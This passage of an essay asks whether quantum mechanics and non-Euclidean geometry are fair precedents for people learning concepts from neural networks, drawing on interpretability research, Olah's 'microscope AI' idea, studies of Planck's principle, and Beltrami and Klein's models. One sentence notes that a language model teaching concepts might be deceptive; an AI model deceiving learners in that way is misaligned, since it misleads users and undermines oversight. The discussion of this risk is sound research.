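# Whether past conceptual revolutions are a fair precedent for learning concepts from machine-learning models

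## The argument from past revolutions and what it must show

In machine learning, a program acquires a skill from examples, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote. A machine-learned concept is a pattern or distinction that the trained program, or model, represents internally and uses. People have no words for some of these concepts.

Some scientists doubt that people will be able to learn such concepts. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins. In the excerpt, Mario Krenn, a Tübingen researcher working on AI for physics, expects that computers will produce solutions physicists can no longer understand, probably soon. Krenn calls this the "dystopia of future science", though he thinks that tools, perhaps AI tools, could break the solutions into manageable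 pieces.

The hopeful reply appeals to history. Quantum theory gives probabilities where earlier physics gave definite outcomes. Non-Euclidean geometry has triangles whose angles do not add up to 180 degrees. Statistics draws firm conclusions from chance. All three offended common sense, and all three are now coursework. One informal version of the reply points out that linear algebra and category theory, two abstract branches of mathematics, would look alien to a hunter-gatherer, and students learn them anyway. Set out in steps, this is the precedent argument:

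1. Quantum theory, non-Euclidean geometry and statistics defied the intuitions of the people who first met them.
2. People mastered all three anyway, and now teach them to ordinary students.
3. Machine-learned concepts resemble these ideas in whatever made mastery possible.
4. Therefore people can master machine-learned concepts too.

The first two premises are matters of history. The third does most of the work and is easy to leave unsaid.

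The argument from past revolutions can have a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak conclusion is that people can master some machine-learned concepts that they do not have now, and one clear example would establish it. The strong conclusion is that people can in time master every machine-learned concept that matters. Examples cannot establish this, however many there are, because it includes concepts in models that nobody has built yet.

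Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, state two similar claims under the name "Explanatory Optimism". Their strong principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, so long as it falls within a certain class of explanatory complexity, which they leave for others to define. Their weak principle is that people can understand most of what is important, which is a considerably stronger claim than the "some" of the weak precedent argument. They offer both principles as conjectures without arguing for either, and the precedent argument is one candidate for supporting them. They also allow the learner plenty of time, good explanations, memory devices and other mental tools, which seems fair, since people also rely on paper to learn quantum mechanics. But they conjecture only that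 a suitable explanation exists, and somebody still has to find it. The physicist Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, doubts that one always exists and thinks some machine concepts may remain permanently beyond human understanding.

### What it means for a network to hold a concept

The models at issue are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in numbers that encode an image, a chess position or a piece of text. Each unit in the next layer (a "neuron") multiplies those numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

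*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

The *x*s are the incoming numbers, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is a constant, and the result *a* is the neuron's activation. The activations of one layer feed the next, and the last layer produces the answer. Before training, the weights are random and the answers are useless. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, measures the error in an answer, calculates which way to shift each weight to reduce it, and shifts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over a great many examples, and nobody decides what any neuron should stand for.

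Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers know every weight in a network exactly and can rerun any experiment perfectly, but still do not know how the network does what it does. Researchers lack a description at the level of concepts. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah gives examples of such descriptions from image-recognition networks: one neuron detects cars, another detects curves, and another detects floppy ears. Researchers call such a unit of meaning a feature. A feature can also be a pattern across many neurons, which is harder to spot.

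Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for whether a pattern of activations in a network represents something, such as floppy ears. The first test is information. The pattern must track floppy ears closely enough that a small separate program, called a probe, can detect them from the activations. The second is use. If researchers delete that information from the activations, the network should get worse at its task, such as telling a spaniel from a terrier. The third is misrepresentation. If researchers copy the pattern into the network while it processes a picture of a prick-eared dog, the network should tend to treat the dog as floppy-eared. A pattern that passes all three tests counts as a representation. None of the tests depends on humans having a word for the property, so a pattern can pass them even if it represents a property that no person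 has ever picked out.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) describe the machine's concepts, *M*, and human concepts, *H*, as overlapping sets, and focus on *M* − *H*, the concepts that the machine has and people lack. They suspect that even the concepts in the overlap are not fully shared, because a network's concept of a positive film review, for example, may differ from the human one in ways nobody has noticed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a smaller set within *M* − *H*, here called *A*, of alien concepts, which no effort or explanation will translate into human terms. In these terms, the weak form of the precedent argument is that some members of *M* − *H* lie outside *A*, and the strong form is that *A* contains nothing that matters.

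### Microscope AI

Whether *A* is small matters a great deal for one proposal in AI safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) reports Olah's idea of using machine learning as a microscope. People would train a model to predict some body of data, examine its internals to study what it has learned, and use that knowledge to decide what to do themselves. The usual plan is instead to train an agent and let it act in the world. Olah's example is Google Translate, which people ordinarily use for its translations. A microscope would give them access to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network.

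The scheme works only if the person using the microscope can understand what it shows. Hubinger mentions that some automated process might turn the insights into action, but people would then be trusting a second system to interpret the first, which defeats much of the purpose of not building agents. (Olah himself thought microscopes unlikely to keep up with agents commercially, and put most of his hope in other approaches.) Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, suggest another route that also depends on a person grasping the concepts. A language model teaches them in conversation and adapts to what the person already knows. They concede that examining the model's internals may suit high-stakes cases better, since the model doing the teaching might be deceptive.

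### Olah's curve

How hard it will be to learn concepts from models depends on how those concepts change as the models get stronger. Hubinger describes a graph of Olah's guess, with the strength of a model along the bottom and the ease of understanding it up the side. Very simple models are easy to understand. Linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, gives a handful of coefficients that anyone can read. Larger models are confusing. Olah's theory was that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes, while stronger models can express the concepts themselves, so the curve rises again. His evidence was that InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. He expected the curve to keep rising until models reached roughly human level, and then to fall as the concepts remained crisp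 but became "quite alien".

Hubinger stressed that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's views, and suggested that the fall at the end of the graph might only apply to people working without AI assistance. When a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a superhuman Go program, belonged on the graph, Olah gave an answer that he called wild speculation. He thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He expected the downward stretch to consist of abstractions that are extremely useful once internalised but take more and more effort to internalise. If he was right, the weak form of the precedent argument holds, and the strong form depends on how much time and effort the learning takes. People could learn each concept, but perhaps not all of them, and perhaps not before the next model arrives.

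Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected something similar before he knew of Olah's view. He guessed that AI systems would become more interpretable as they began to use the concepts that people use, and that sufficiently intelligent ones would eventually find better concepts that were alien to people. He thought that point was fairly far off, and that a system ten times as intelligent as a person would probably still use concepts that people could understand. For much stronger systems, he thought people should hand the problem to the AI systems they could still follow.

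These forecasts date from around 2019 and deserve only limited weight, as Olah himself later said. In a comment under *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* he explained that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 as a vague intuition. In the same discussion, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted that the graph fits language models at all, because tiny image networks are very hard to interpret but tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) turned out to be fairly easy.

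Newer work also weakens the link between a model's strength and how easy it is to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer had been easy to interpret. With later improvements in network design, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the broader lesson as a working hypothesis, but if it holds, some of what Olah attributed to strength was due to design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that models became easier to understand as their makers increased the computing power for training a thousandfold. However, the makers had trained these models to use human-understandable concepts, so the finding is little evidence about models without that constraint. The precedent argument has to hold for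 those unconstrained models, at the far right of Olah's graph.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* refines the curve by separating everyday perceptual concepts from theoretical ones. There may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people already use, so perceptual concepts should stay familiar however strong the model. But physicists have repeatedly replaced their theoretical concepts since the ancient Greeks, and a stronger mind would presumably continue to replace them. Quantum theory, non-Euclidean geometry and statistics are all theoretical, so these precedents at least involve the relevant kind of concept.

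### When the past is a good guide

The precedent argument is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such arguments: a source resembles a target in some known respects and has a further feature, so the target probably has that feature too. Here the source is the three revolutions, the target is machine-learned concepts, and the further feature is that people mastered the revolutions' concepts.

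Counting resemblances does not show whether such an argument is good. In an example the encyclopedia takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared logic has nothing to do with why swans flock. Mary Hesse, who wrote a standard account of scientific analogy in 1966, required the known similarities to be causally connected to the inferred feature. The encyclopedia describes this requirement as too strict, because it would rule out analogies in mathematics, but still requires the similarities to be relevant to the conclusion.

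The popular version of the precedent argument falls well short of that standard. It points out that quantum theory and machine-learned concepts are both counterintuitive, but counterintuitiveness made quantum theory harder to learn. For the precedent to hold, machine-learned concepts must share whatever helped people overcome that difficulty. We can find out whether they do by asking four questions of any case, old or new.

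- Origin: who found the idea? When a person finds it, at least one human mind has some hold on it from the first day. A concept inside a model starts with none. There is also a possible selection effect here, since ideas that nobody could grasp would hardly have gone down in history as revolutions.
- Size: how long is the shortest adequate statement of it? A compact statement is a formula, definition or rule short enough for one person to hold and apply. Olah believed that researchers could in principle turn a whole network into code that people can read, but Hubinger reports him saying that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. People can understand any page of that. Nobody carries it in their head.
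- Derivation: did the idea arrive with a chain of steps leading to it from what people already accepted? A sceptic can walk such a chain at their own speed.
- Pace: how fast did people take it up? Carter (2026), in *The Legibility Problem*, notes that past changes of framework took generations and warns that AI could compress them into years or months. An idea that people need forty years to absorb is small comfort if the models have moved on in one.

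Much of the disagreement about whether people understand a machine's idea comes from using "take up" and "master" loosely. Absorbing an idea has four grades: checking that it is right, using it to get good answers in new cases, explaining why it works in terms that other experts can follow, and teaching it to ordinary students.

Something can meet one grade without meeting another. Carter observes that millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some seventy years, yet researchers still do not fully understand how it works, so it meets the grade of using but not of explaining. Teaching is the hardest grade to fake. King (2026) recounts in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the computer scientist Donald Michie put it at the top of his own scale for machine learning, where "ultra-strong" learning requires the machine to teach people what it has found. The second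 premise of the precedent argument puts the three revolutions at this grade, so a machine-learned concept that people can only check or use has not matched them.

### Concepts, results and proofs

News about AI and human understanding tends to confuse results, proofs and concepts. A result is something a model outputs, such as a prediction, a move in a game or the answer to a mathematical question. A proof is a chain of steps that establishes a mathematical result. A concept, in the sense that matters for microscope AI, is a pattern inside the model, and it may never appear in the output. People who use Google Translate can read a perfect French sentence and learn nothing about how the network handles French grammar. Similarly, a mathematician can follow every line of a machine's proof without finding out what pattern in the network led to those lines. Carter therefore treats the models'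 outputs and their inner workings as separate problems, and worries about the outputs rather than about seeing inside the models.

The two AI results in mathematics from 2026 are less direct evidence about the precedent argument than a concept that researchers have read out of a network. They test whether people can understand a strange finding from a machine, under favourable conditions, because a proof includes its own derivation. If mathematicians understand the results easily, it does not follow that anyone could have read the ideas behind them out of the network's activations. Difficulty would be more informative, because if mathematicians cannot understand a finding with every step written out, there is little reason to expect them to do better with a bare list of numbers.

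## Quantum mechanics: a strange theory with a short statement

Physicists took about 25 years to develop quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and smaller things. In 1900 Max Planck accounted for the light that hot objects give off by assuming that matter exchanges energy in packets of fixed size. In 1925 Werner Heisenberg worked out a mechanics of the atom in terms of measurable quantities, such as the frequencies of the light an atom emits. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published an equation that describes an electron as a wave, and Max Born proposed that the squared size of the wave at a place gives the probability of finding the electron there. Paul Dirac's textbook *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics* set out the theory in a single framework in 1930.

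The path was less straight than these dates make it look. In *Textbooks and the Emergence of a Conceptual Trajectory*, the historian of physics David Kaiser (2013) wonders whether any coherent line of thought connects Planck's papers of 1900 with those of the mid-1920s. Physicists who worked side by side held competing views, and Kaiser suggests that writing textbooks helped to narrow the differences. Lecture courses at Cambridge alone led to three textbooks between 1926 and 1930, two by George Birtwistle and then a very different one by Dirac. Shortly after the First World War, the physicist Charles Galton Darwin had complained in a letter to Niels Bohr that physics and applied mathematics at Cambridge were "in an awful state" (quoted in Navarro 2013, *Teaching Quantum Physics in Cambridge*).

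People found every piece of quantum mechanics and chose its form. A physicist looking for a theory of the atom keeps the versions that physicists can calculate with and drops the rest, so it is not very surprising that the surviving version was one they could use. Gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the error, whether or not people can calculate with it.

### A rule that fits on one line

The finished theory has a small core. Every physical system has a state, which is a list of numbers. Schrödinger's equation describes how the state changes over time, and Born's rule turns the state into probabilities for measurement results.

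The simplest example is spin, a property that makes an electron behave like a tiny bar magnet. Suppose a physicist prepares an electron with its spin pointing up and then measures the spin along an axis tilted away from the vertical by an angle *θ*. With an ordinary magnet, the measurement would pick up part of its strength: half of it at 60 degrees, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The electron never gives half. It gives one of two results, "up" at full strength or "down" at full strength along the tilted axis. To find the odds, the physicist rewrites the original state as a mixture of the two tilted ones:

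(up) = cos(*θ*/2) × (tilted up) + sin(*θ*/2) × (tilted down)

Born's rule says to square the number in front of a result to get its probability:

*P*(tilted up) = cos²(*θ*/2)

At 60 degrees, half the angle is 30 degrees, the cosine of that is about 0.866, and its square is 0.75. Out of a thousand identically prepared electrons, about 750 will come out "up" and 250 "down", and physicists cannot use the theory to predict which result a particular electron will give.

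If the physicist measures the prepared electron along the vertical straight away, the result is "up" every time. If the physicist measures along the tilted axis first, the vertical measurement then gives "up" only 62.5 percent of the time. No everyday object behaves like this, yet anyone with a pocket calculator can work out the percentage. The tilted measurement leaves the electron pointing one way or the other along the tilted axis, and the same formula then applies again. The probability of "up" is 0.75 × 0.75 for the electrons that came out "up" the first time, plus 0.25 × 0.25 for those that came out "down".

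So the theory has a compact statement in the sense that matters for the precedent argument. But the statement is short only for a reader who already knows what a cosine and a probability are, which takes a good part of a school education to learn. Applying a short rule can also require very long lists of numbers. The state of one spin takes two numbers, the state of two spins takes four, and each further spin doubles the list, so fifty spins take about a quadrillion. Physicists can remember the rule, but they use approximations and computers to deal with the long lists. A concept inside a neural network might have a similarly short statement that nobody has found yet, or it might consist only of a long list of numbers.

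### What physicists had to hold on to

Nobody could have derived the spin rule from classical physics, the physics of Newton and his successors, because the rule contradicts it. Heisenberg and Schrödinger reached their equations partly by analogy and inspired guessing. Physicists accepted the starting points of quantum mechanics without deriving them from what they already believed, which makes it a more encouraging precedent in this respect than a theorem would be, but they had several other things to rely on.

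Much of the mathematics was old. Born recognised Heisenberg's unfamiliar tables of numbers as matrices, which mathematicians had studied since the nineteenth century. Schrödinger's equation resembled the equations for sound and vibrating strings, which physicists already knew how to solve. The solutions for the hydrogen atom use functions named after Edmond Laguerre, who died in 1886.

Quantum mechanics also reproduces classical results in the right circumstances. In the spin example, if "up" counts as +1 and "down" as −1, the average over many electrons at 60 degrees is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the same value the ordinary magnet gave. The two agree at every angle, because cos²(*θ*/2) − sin²(*θ*/2) equals cos *θ*. A physicist who distrusted the new theory could check that it agreed with the old one wherever the old one was known to work.

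Students could also practice on exercises whose answers could be checked against experiment. A student who calculates the energy levels of hydrogen can catch mistakes by comparing the answer with spectral lines that experimenters had measured decades earlier. People can build skill this way even while the meaning of the equations bothers them.

Finally, learners could ask the inventors, or people who had studied with them, about whatever the early papers left out. *Quantum Legacies* (Kaiser, 2020) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer studied under Born in Göttingen while Born and Heisenberg were still working out the theory. Oppenheimer published a dozen papers there, finished a doctorate in the spring of 1927 and took the subject back to California. Felix Bloch, who taught it at Stanford, had studied with Heisenberg.

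A trained network provides some of this. Researchers can often test a proposed interpretation of a feature on new inputs, which is a little like checking an exercise. But gradient descent produced the feature, so there is no author they can ask what it means.

### From Göttingen to the first-year course

Oppenheimer began teaching quantum mechanics at Berkeley in 1929. One graduate student registered for credit and twenty-five more came to listen. The students complained to the head of department that the lectures went too fast, and Oppenheimer complained that he had to go so slowly. The course later became so popular that students attended it more than once, and one went on hunger strike until Oppenheimer let her attend for a fourth time.

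Most American students had no such course. According to Kaiser, many physicists in the United States were still earning doctorates around 1940 without taking a class in quantum theory. After the Second World War the courses multiplied. By the mid-1950s a typical class for first-year graduate students had forty to sixty people, and classes at Berkeley and MIT had more than a hundred. In 1961 Richard Feynman and colleagues at Caltech put quantum theory into the final third of a course for first-year undergraduates. The printed lectures sold more than 130,000 copies within six years, though many of the buyers were advanced students and teaching staff. Feynman later conceded that the experiment had been a bit too ambitious.

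How long quantum mechanics took to learn therefore depends on which learners are counted. Specialists were using the theory within a year or two of Heisenberg's paper. It took about twenty-five years to become a normal part of a physicist's training, and thirty-six to reach a class of beginners, some of whom found it too hard. Much of that delay probably had little to do with the difficulty of the ideas. Countries needed teachers before they could offer courses, and *Quantum mechanics as stimulus* describes how American interest in the theory brought in money for postdoctoral fellowships and for institutes where theorists could work together. The war then interrupted this expansion.

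What students learned also changed. In 1939 Oppenheimer was still spending nearly a fifth of the course on conceptual puzzles, such as what it means for a theory to give only probabilities. Two of his former students then wrote textbooks. David Bohm's, from 1951, opened with several chapters on those puzzles and introduced Schrödinger's equation on page 191. Leonard Schiff's, from 1949, introduced it on page 21 and had an excellent set of calculation problems. Reviewers praised both, but Schiff's became the standard. The competition was hardly fair, because Bohm refused to name names to the House Un-American Activities Committee and lost his position at Princeton within months of publication. But other textbooks also emphasized calculation. Kaiser counted 6,261 homework problems in thirty-three American graduate textbooks published between 1949 and 1979, and only about 10 percent required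 any discussion in words. One Berkeley physicist recalled approvingly that Schiff's book had kept him too busy for "pseudo-philosophical speculations about the True Meaning of quantum mechanics".

Kaiser's evidence suggests that physicists spent less time teaching the old questions because classes had grown, not because they had answered the questions or shown them to be empty. Across the departments whose lecture notes he compared, a threefold rise in enrolment went with a fivefold fall in the share of time spent on conceptual problems. This is only a correlation, but some of the details support this explanation. Lothar Nordheim, a veteran of the Manhattan Project, had a background much like that of the physicists who taught calculation to big classes, yet in 1950 he was taking a dozen students at Duke slowly through the conceptual puzzles. When enrolments collapsed around 1970, conceptual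 questions returned. In Stanford's 1972 examination for graduate students, 40 percent of the problems included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the earlier share.

### Which grades physicists reached

Physicists can check quantum mechanics, use it, and teach it to ordinary students, although for some decades they mostly taught students to calculate. Kaiser rejects the idea that this was dumbing down, because the later editions of Schiff's book gave new graduate students problems that would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier.

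Explaining is the disputed grade, partly because the word has two meanings here. Physicists can use the theory to explain why hydrogen glows in particular colours or why a particle sometimes gets through a barrier that should stop it. They do not agree on why the theory itself works, including what the state stands for and how a spread of probabilities turns into one definite result. Kaiser says in his 2013 essay that significant problems of interpretation are still open. Feynman told graduate students that such questions were "not necessary for the further development of physics". He may well have been right, but that only gives physicists a reason to leave the questions unanswered.

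The four grades therefore need not be reached in order. Quantum mechanics reached teaching, the grade that looked hardest to fake, while explaining was still unsettled. Edward Gerjuoy, another of Oppenheimer's former students, warned in a 1950s review of Schiff's second edition that a student who is busy verifying algebra easily comes to believe that this is what learning quantum mechanics means.

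The second premise of the precedent argument is therefore true in a weaker sense than it first appears. If quantum mechanics counts as mastered, so should a machine-learned concept that people can use reliably and teach, even if nobody can say why it works. That would be enough for many purposes, but less reassuring to someone who wanted to understand a model's concepts to decide whether to trust it.

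### Planck's remark and the studies that tested it

Planck wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth seldom converts its opponents, and that it takes hold as they die and younger scientists who have known it from the start replace them. If this were generally true, a strange idea would take decades to gain acceptance even if explained well, and the precedent argument would be of little use to people trying to keep up with models that change every few months.

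Planck's remark grew out of the cold reception of his 1879 doctoral thesis on thermodynamics, the physics of heat, rather than out of quantum theory. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a paper on plant physiology that borrows his complaint, recounts that none of his teachers saw the point of the thesis, that Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it and that Hermann von Helmholtz had apparently not read it. By Planck's own account, though, general acceptance came not much more than ten years after the first rebuffs, which is too soon for a generation to have died out.

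Quantum mechanics only partly fits the remark. Heisenberg and Dirac were both 23 in 1925, and *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), a study of Nobel laureates, found that the age at which physicists did their great work shifted especially sharply around the time quantum mechanics emerged. But older physicists helped write the theory as well as resisting it. Schrödinger was 38 when he published his equation, and Born was 43 when he proposed the probability rule.

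In 1978, David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the remark on Darwin's theory of evolution. They compared the ages of British scientists in 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, with the dates at which each accepted that species evolve. Among the large majority who accepted this by 1869, older scientists did so as quickly as younger ones. The few who still had not accepted it were almost ten years older on average. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, describes another study of the same decade, which followed the written opinions of 78 scientists and also found that age had no influence.

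In geology the effect was reversed for a time. Before 1966 most earth scientists rejected the idea that continents move. A study of 96 of them in North America found that those who had accepted the idea by 1963 were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* suggests that older scientists had safer jobs and could risk an unorthodox view. Once the evidence from the sea floor came in, most of the field changed its mind within a few years. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, concludes from cases like these that the vast majority of scientists change their minds when the arguments are good. His conclusion is more encouraging for quantum mechanics, which had spectral lines and correct predictions to support it, than for a concept that comes out of a network without an argument.

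The largest test concerns everyday science. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups articles by content to identify 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had worked, and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a scientist's death, publications by former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while publications by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. The newcomers' extra work was disproportionately important, with their output of articles in the top 1 percent by citations rising by about 38 percent. They mostly came from other fields and drew on different literature. Outsiders had apparently preferred not to challenge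 a famous scientist in that scientist's own subfield, and the eminent scientists do not seem to have kept them out by controlling money or journals.

This is good evidence that prominent people can hold back a field, but it is little evidence of how long anyone needs to understand a strange idea. Azoulay and colleagues measured who published, not whether anyone changed their mind. They also warn against applying the result to sciences with a different structure. They distinguish the routine research they studied from revolutions, for which they say earlier tests gave Planck's claim little support. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, also on biomedicine, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on recent ideas, and that papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to do so.

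Together, the studies make it unlikely that quantum mechanics could gain acceptance only after its older opponents had died. They cannot show that scientists accept every good idea that quickly, because the selection effect applies here too. Both Darwin's theory and continental movement are ideas that scientists eventually accepted.

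## Non-Euclidean geometry: acceptance through translation

Non-Euclidean geometry is simpler to state than quantum mechanics, yet people took much longer to accept it. It grew out of doubts about the fifth postulate of Euclid's *Elements*, a Greek work from about 300 BC that deduces geometry from a few postulates. In its modern form, the postulate says that through any point not on a given line there is exactly one parallel, a line in the same plane that never meets the first.

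Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other postulates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* recounts two of the attempts. In the seventeenth century, John Wallis proved it only by assuming that figures of the same shape come in different sizes, which itself needed proof. Girolamo Saccheri assumed that the postulate was false and looked for a contradiction. After a long series of theorems, he reached one that seemed "repugnant to the nature of the straight line" and took it for the contradiction, but it contradicted only Euclid's idea of a straight line.

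Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia (1829) and János Bolyai in Hungary (1832) independently published the theory that Saccheri had been trying to refute. They assumed that many lines through the point never meet the given line, kept the other postulates, and worked out what follows. A reader who knows Euclid has to learn only one new postulate and can follow the rest by ordinary deduction.

Several other people reached the same idea or came close. Carl Friedrich Gauss, the leading mathematician of the time, had been working on it since the 1790s but published nothing about it for fear of scandal. In 1818 a law professor named Schweikart sent Gauss an account of a similar geometry. An idea that several people find independently is within human reach.

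### A triangle with three 45-degree angles

In Lobachevsky's geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. The shortfall, called the defect, is proportional to the triangle's area. Like areas, the defects of the pieces add up to the defect of the whole when a triangle is divided. If a line from one corner cuts a triangle in two, the six angles of the pieces add up to the three original angles plus the 180 degrees where the cut meets the opposite side. The combined defect of the pieces is 360 degrees minus this sum, which equals the defect of the original triangle.

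The constant of proportionality depends on the curvature. A sphere has positive curvature, because it bends the same way in every direction. A saddle has negative curvature, because it bends up from front to back and down from side to side. On a surface whose curvature is −1 everywhere, and with angles in radians (so that 180 degrees is π), the rule is:

area = π − (*α* + *β* + *γ*)

If all three angles are 45 degrees, or π/4, they add up to 3π/4, and the area is π/4. Every triangle with these angles has this area, so none is a larger copy of another. Eight of them fit around a point, compared with six equilateral triangles in Euclid's plane. No triangle has an area greater than π, however long its sides are.

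Small triangles in hyperbolic space are almost the same as Euclid's. The angles of a triangle with an area of 0.0001 add up to only about 0.006 degrees less than 180, so people could live in such a space for a long time without noticing. Lobachevsky tried to find out whether we live in one by calculating the angles of triangles between stars, but the results were inconclusive.

### Forty years with few readers

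Hardly anyone accepted the new geometry before the 1860s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry*. Much of this delay came from limited access to the work rather than its difficulty. Lobachevsky's first papers were in Russian, and Bolyai's work was an appendix to a Latin textbook. Gauss praised Lobachevsky in an 1846 letter, but Lobachevsky never learned of it. *On Klein's So-called Non-Euclidean geometry* (A'Campo and Papadopoulos, 2014) reports that mathematicians began to read Lobachevsky only after Gauss's correspondence was published between 1860 and 1865. Jules Hoüel's French translation followed in 1866. Bernhard Riemann described a far more general theory of curved spaces in an 1854 lecture, but it was not published until 1868.

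People who did read the new geometry could raise the serious objection that Lobachevsky and Bolyai had deduced their theorems from an assumption nearly everyone thought false. In 1837 the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton wrote that no "candid and intelligent person" could doubt what Euclid said about parallels. Lobachevsky's theorems had not yet led to a contradiction, but the next one might. MacTutor's *Non-Euclidean geometry* points out that nobody had proved Euclid's geometry free of contradiction either. Mathematicians trusted it because they had used it for centuries.

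Lobachevsky had a partial answer. The formulas for triangles in the new geometry closely match those for triangles on a sphere, so a contradiction in one should produce a contradiction in the other. This may be the first argument of its kind, but few people noticed it.

### Chords for lines

In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami gave the new geometry what he called, in MacTutor's translation, a "real foundation". The historian Jeremy Gray describes the method in *Beltrami, Klein, and the Acceptance of Non-Euclidean Geometry* (2007). Beltrami took the formula for distances on a flat map of a sphere and altered it so that it worked only inside a circle. The inside of the circle then served as Lobachevsky's entire plane, and the circle's chords as the plane's straight lines.

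In this picture, a line has infinitely many parallels through a single point. If the line is the horizontal diameter of a circle of radius 1, and the point is halfway between the centre and the top, then any chord through the point that tilts less than about 26.6 degrees from the horizontal reaches the edge of the circle before it can cross the diameter. Each of these chords is a line that never meets the diameter.

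An obvious complaint is that chords end and straight lines do not. Beltrami's way of measuring distance deals with this, and in 1871 the German mathematician Felix Klein gave an explicit formula. If the chord through two points *P* and *Q* meets the circle at *A* and *B*, in the order *A*, *P*, *Q*, *B*, the new distance for curvature −1 is:

*d*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ log [(*AQ* × *BP*) / (*AP* × *BQ*)]

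The lengths on the right are ordinary ones, and the fraction is called a cross-ratio. For a point at ordinary distance *r* from the centre, the formula reduces to ½ log [(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)]. This gives a distance of 0.55 when *r* is 0.5, 1.47 when *r* is 0.9, 2.65 when *r* is 0.99, and 3.80 when *r* is 0.999. Each further 9 adds about 1.15, so a traveller who covers a fixed distance every day never reaches the edge. Distances between successive points on a chord also add up, because the cross-ratios multiply and the logarithm turns products into sums.

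In *Science and Hypothesis*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré set out another such translation in two columns and called it a dictionary. The translation uses the space above a fixed plane instead of the inside of a circle.

| Lobachevsky's term | Beltrami and Klein | Poincaré |
|---|---|---|
| Plane | Inside of a circle | Part of a sphere that meets the fixed plane at right angles |
| Line | Chord | Part of a circle that meets the fixed plane at right angles |
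| Angle | Given by a formula, and usually not the angle on the page | Ordinary angle |
| Distance | Half the logarithm of a cross-ratio | Logarithm of a cross-ratio |

In Beltrami and Klein's model of hyperbolic geometry, lines look straight but angles are distorted. Poincaré's model shows angles correctly but curves the lines, so a triangle with three 45-degree angles is just a figure with three arcs for sides.

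The dictionaries show that the new geometry is as consistent as the old one. Each of Lobachevsky's postulates, once translated, becomes a statement about chords or arcs that Euclid's geometry can prove. A proper deduction depends only on the relations stated in the postulates, not on what "point" and "line" mean. As Moritz Pasch explained in 1882, if the terms are replaced and the postulates stay true, the theorems stay true as well. So each of Lobachevsky's theorems translates into a theorem of Euclid's. If two of Lobachevsky's theorems contradicted each other, their translations would too, and Euclid's geometry would be inconsistent. Anyone who accepts that Euclid's geometry is consistent therefore has to accept that Lobachevsky's is too, even if they think it describes no real space.

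A dictionary translating Lobachevsky's terms into Euclidean ones completed his derivation. He had started from an assumption that readers rejected, but with the dictionary they could start from the geometry they already believed.

### How much the translation achieved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Beltrami's disc and a similar one of Riemann's with swiftly persuading mathematicians that the new geometry made rigorous sense. The timing fits, but Gauss's letters, Hoüel's translation and Riemann's lecture all appeared within the same few years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Hoüel came across Lobachevsky's writings in 1866, and they convinced him without any model.

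Some people were not persuaded by the translation either. A'Campo and Papadopoulos quote the Italian mathematician Angelo Genocchi, who complained that Klein had replaced the simple notions of distance and angle with complicated definitions, and called the results "extravagant". Arthur Cayley, whose work Klein had built on, suspected a circular argument. In the 1870s the French Academy of Sciences refused to consider papers on non-Euclidean geometry. The philosopher Hermann Lotze called it nonsense. In the 1890s Poincaré still wrote that most mathematicians saw it as "a mere logical curiosity"; the translation could show them that the theory was consistent without giving them a reason to care about it.

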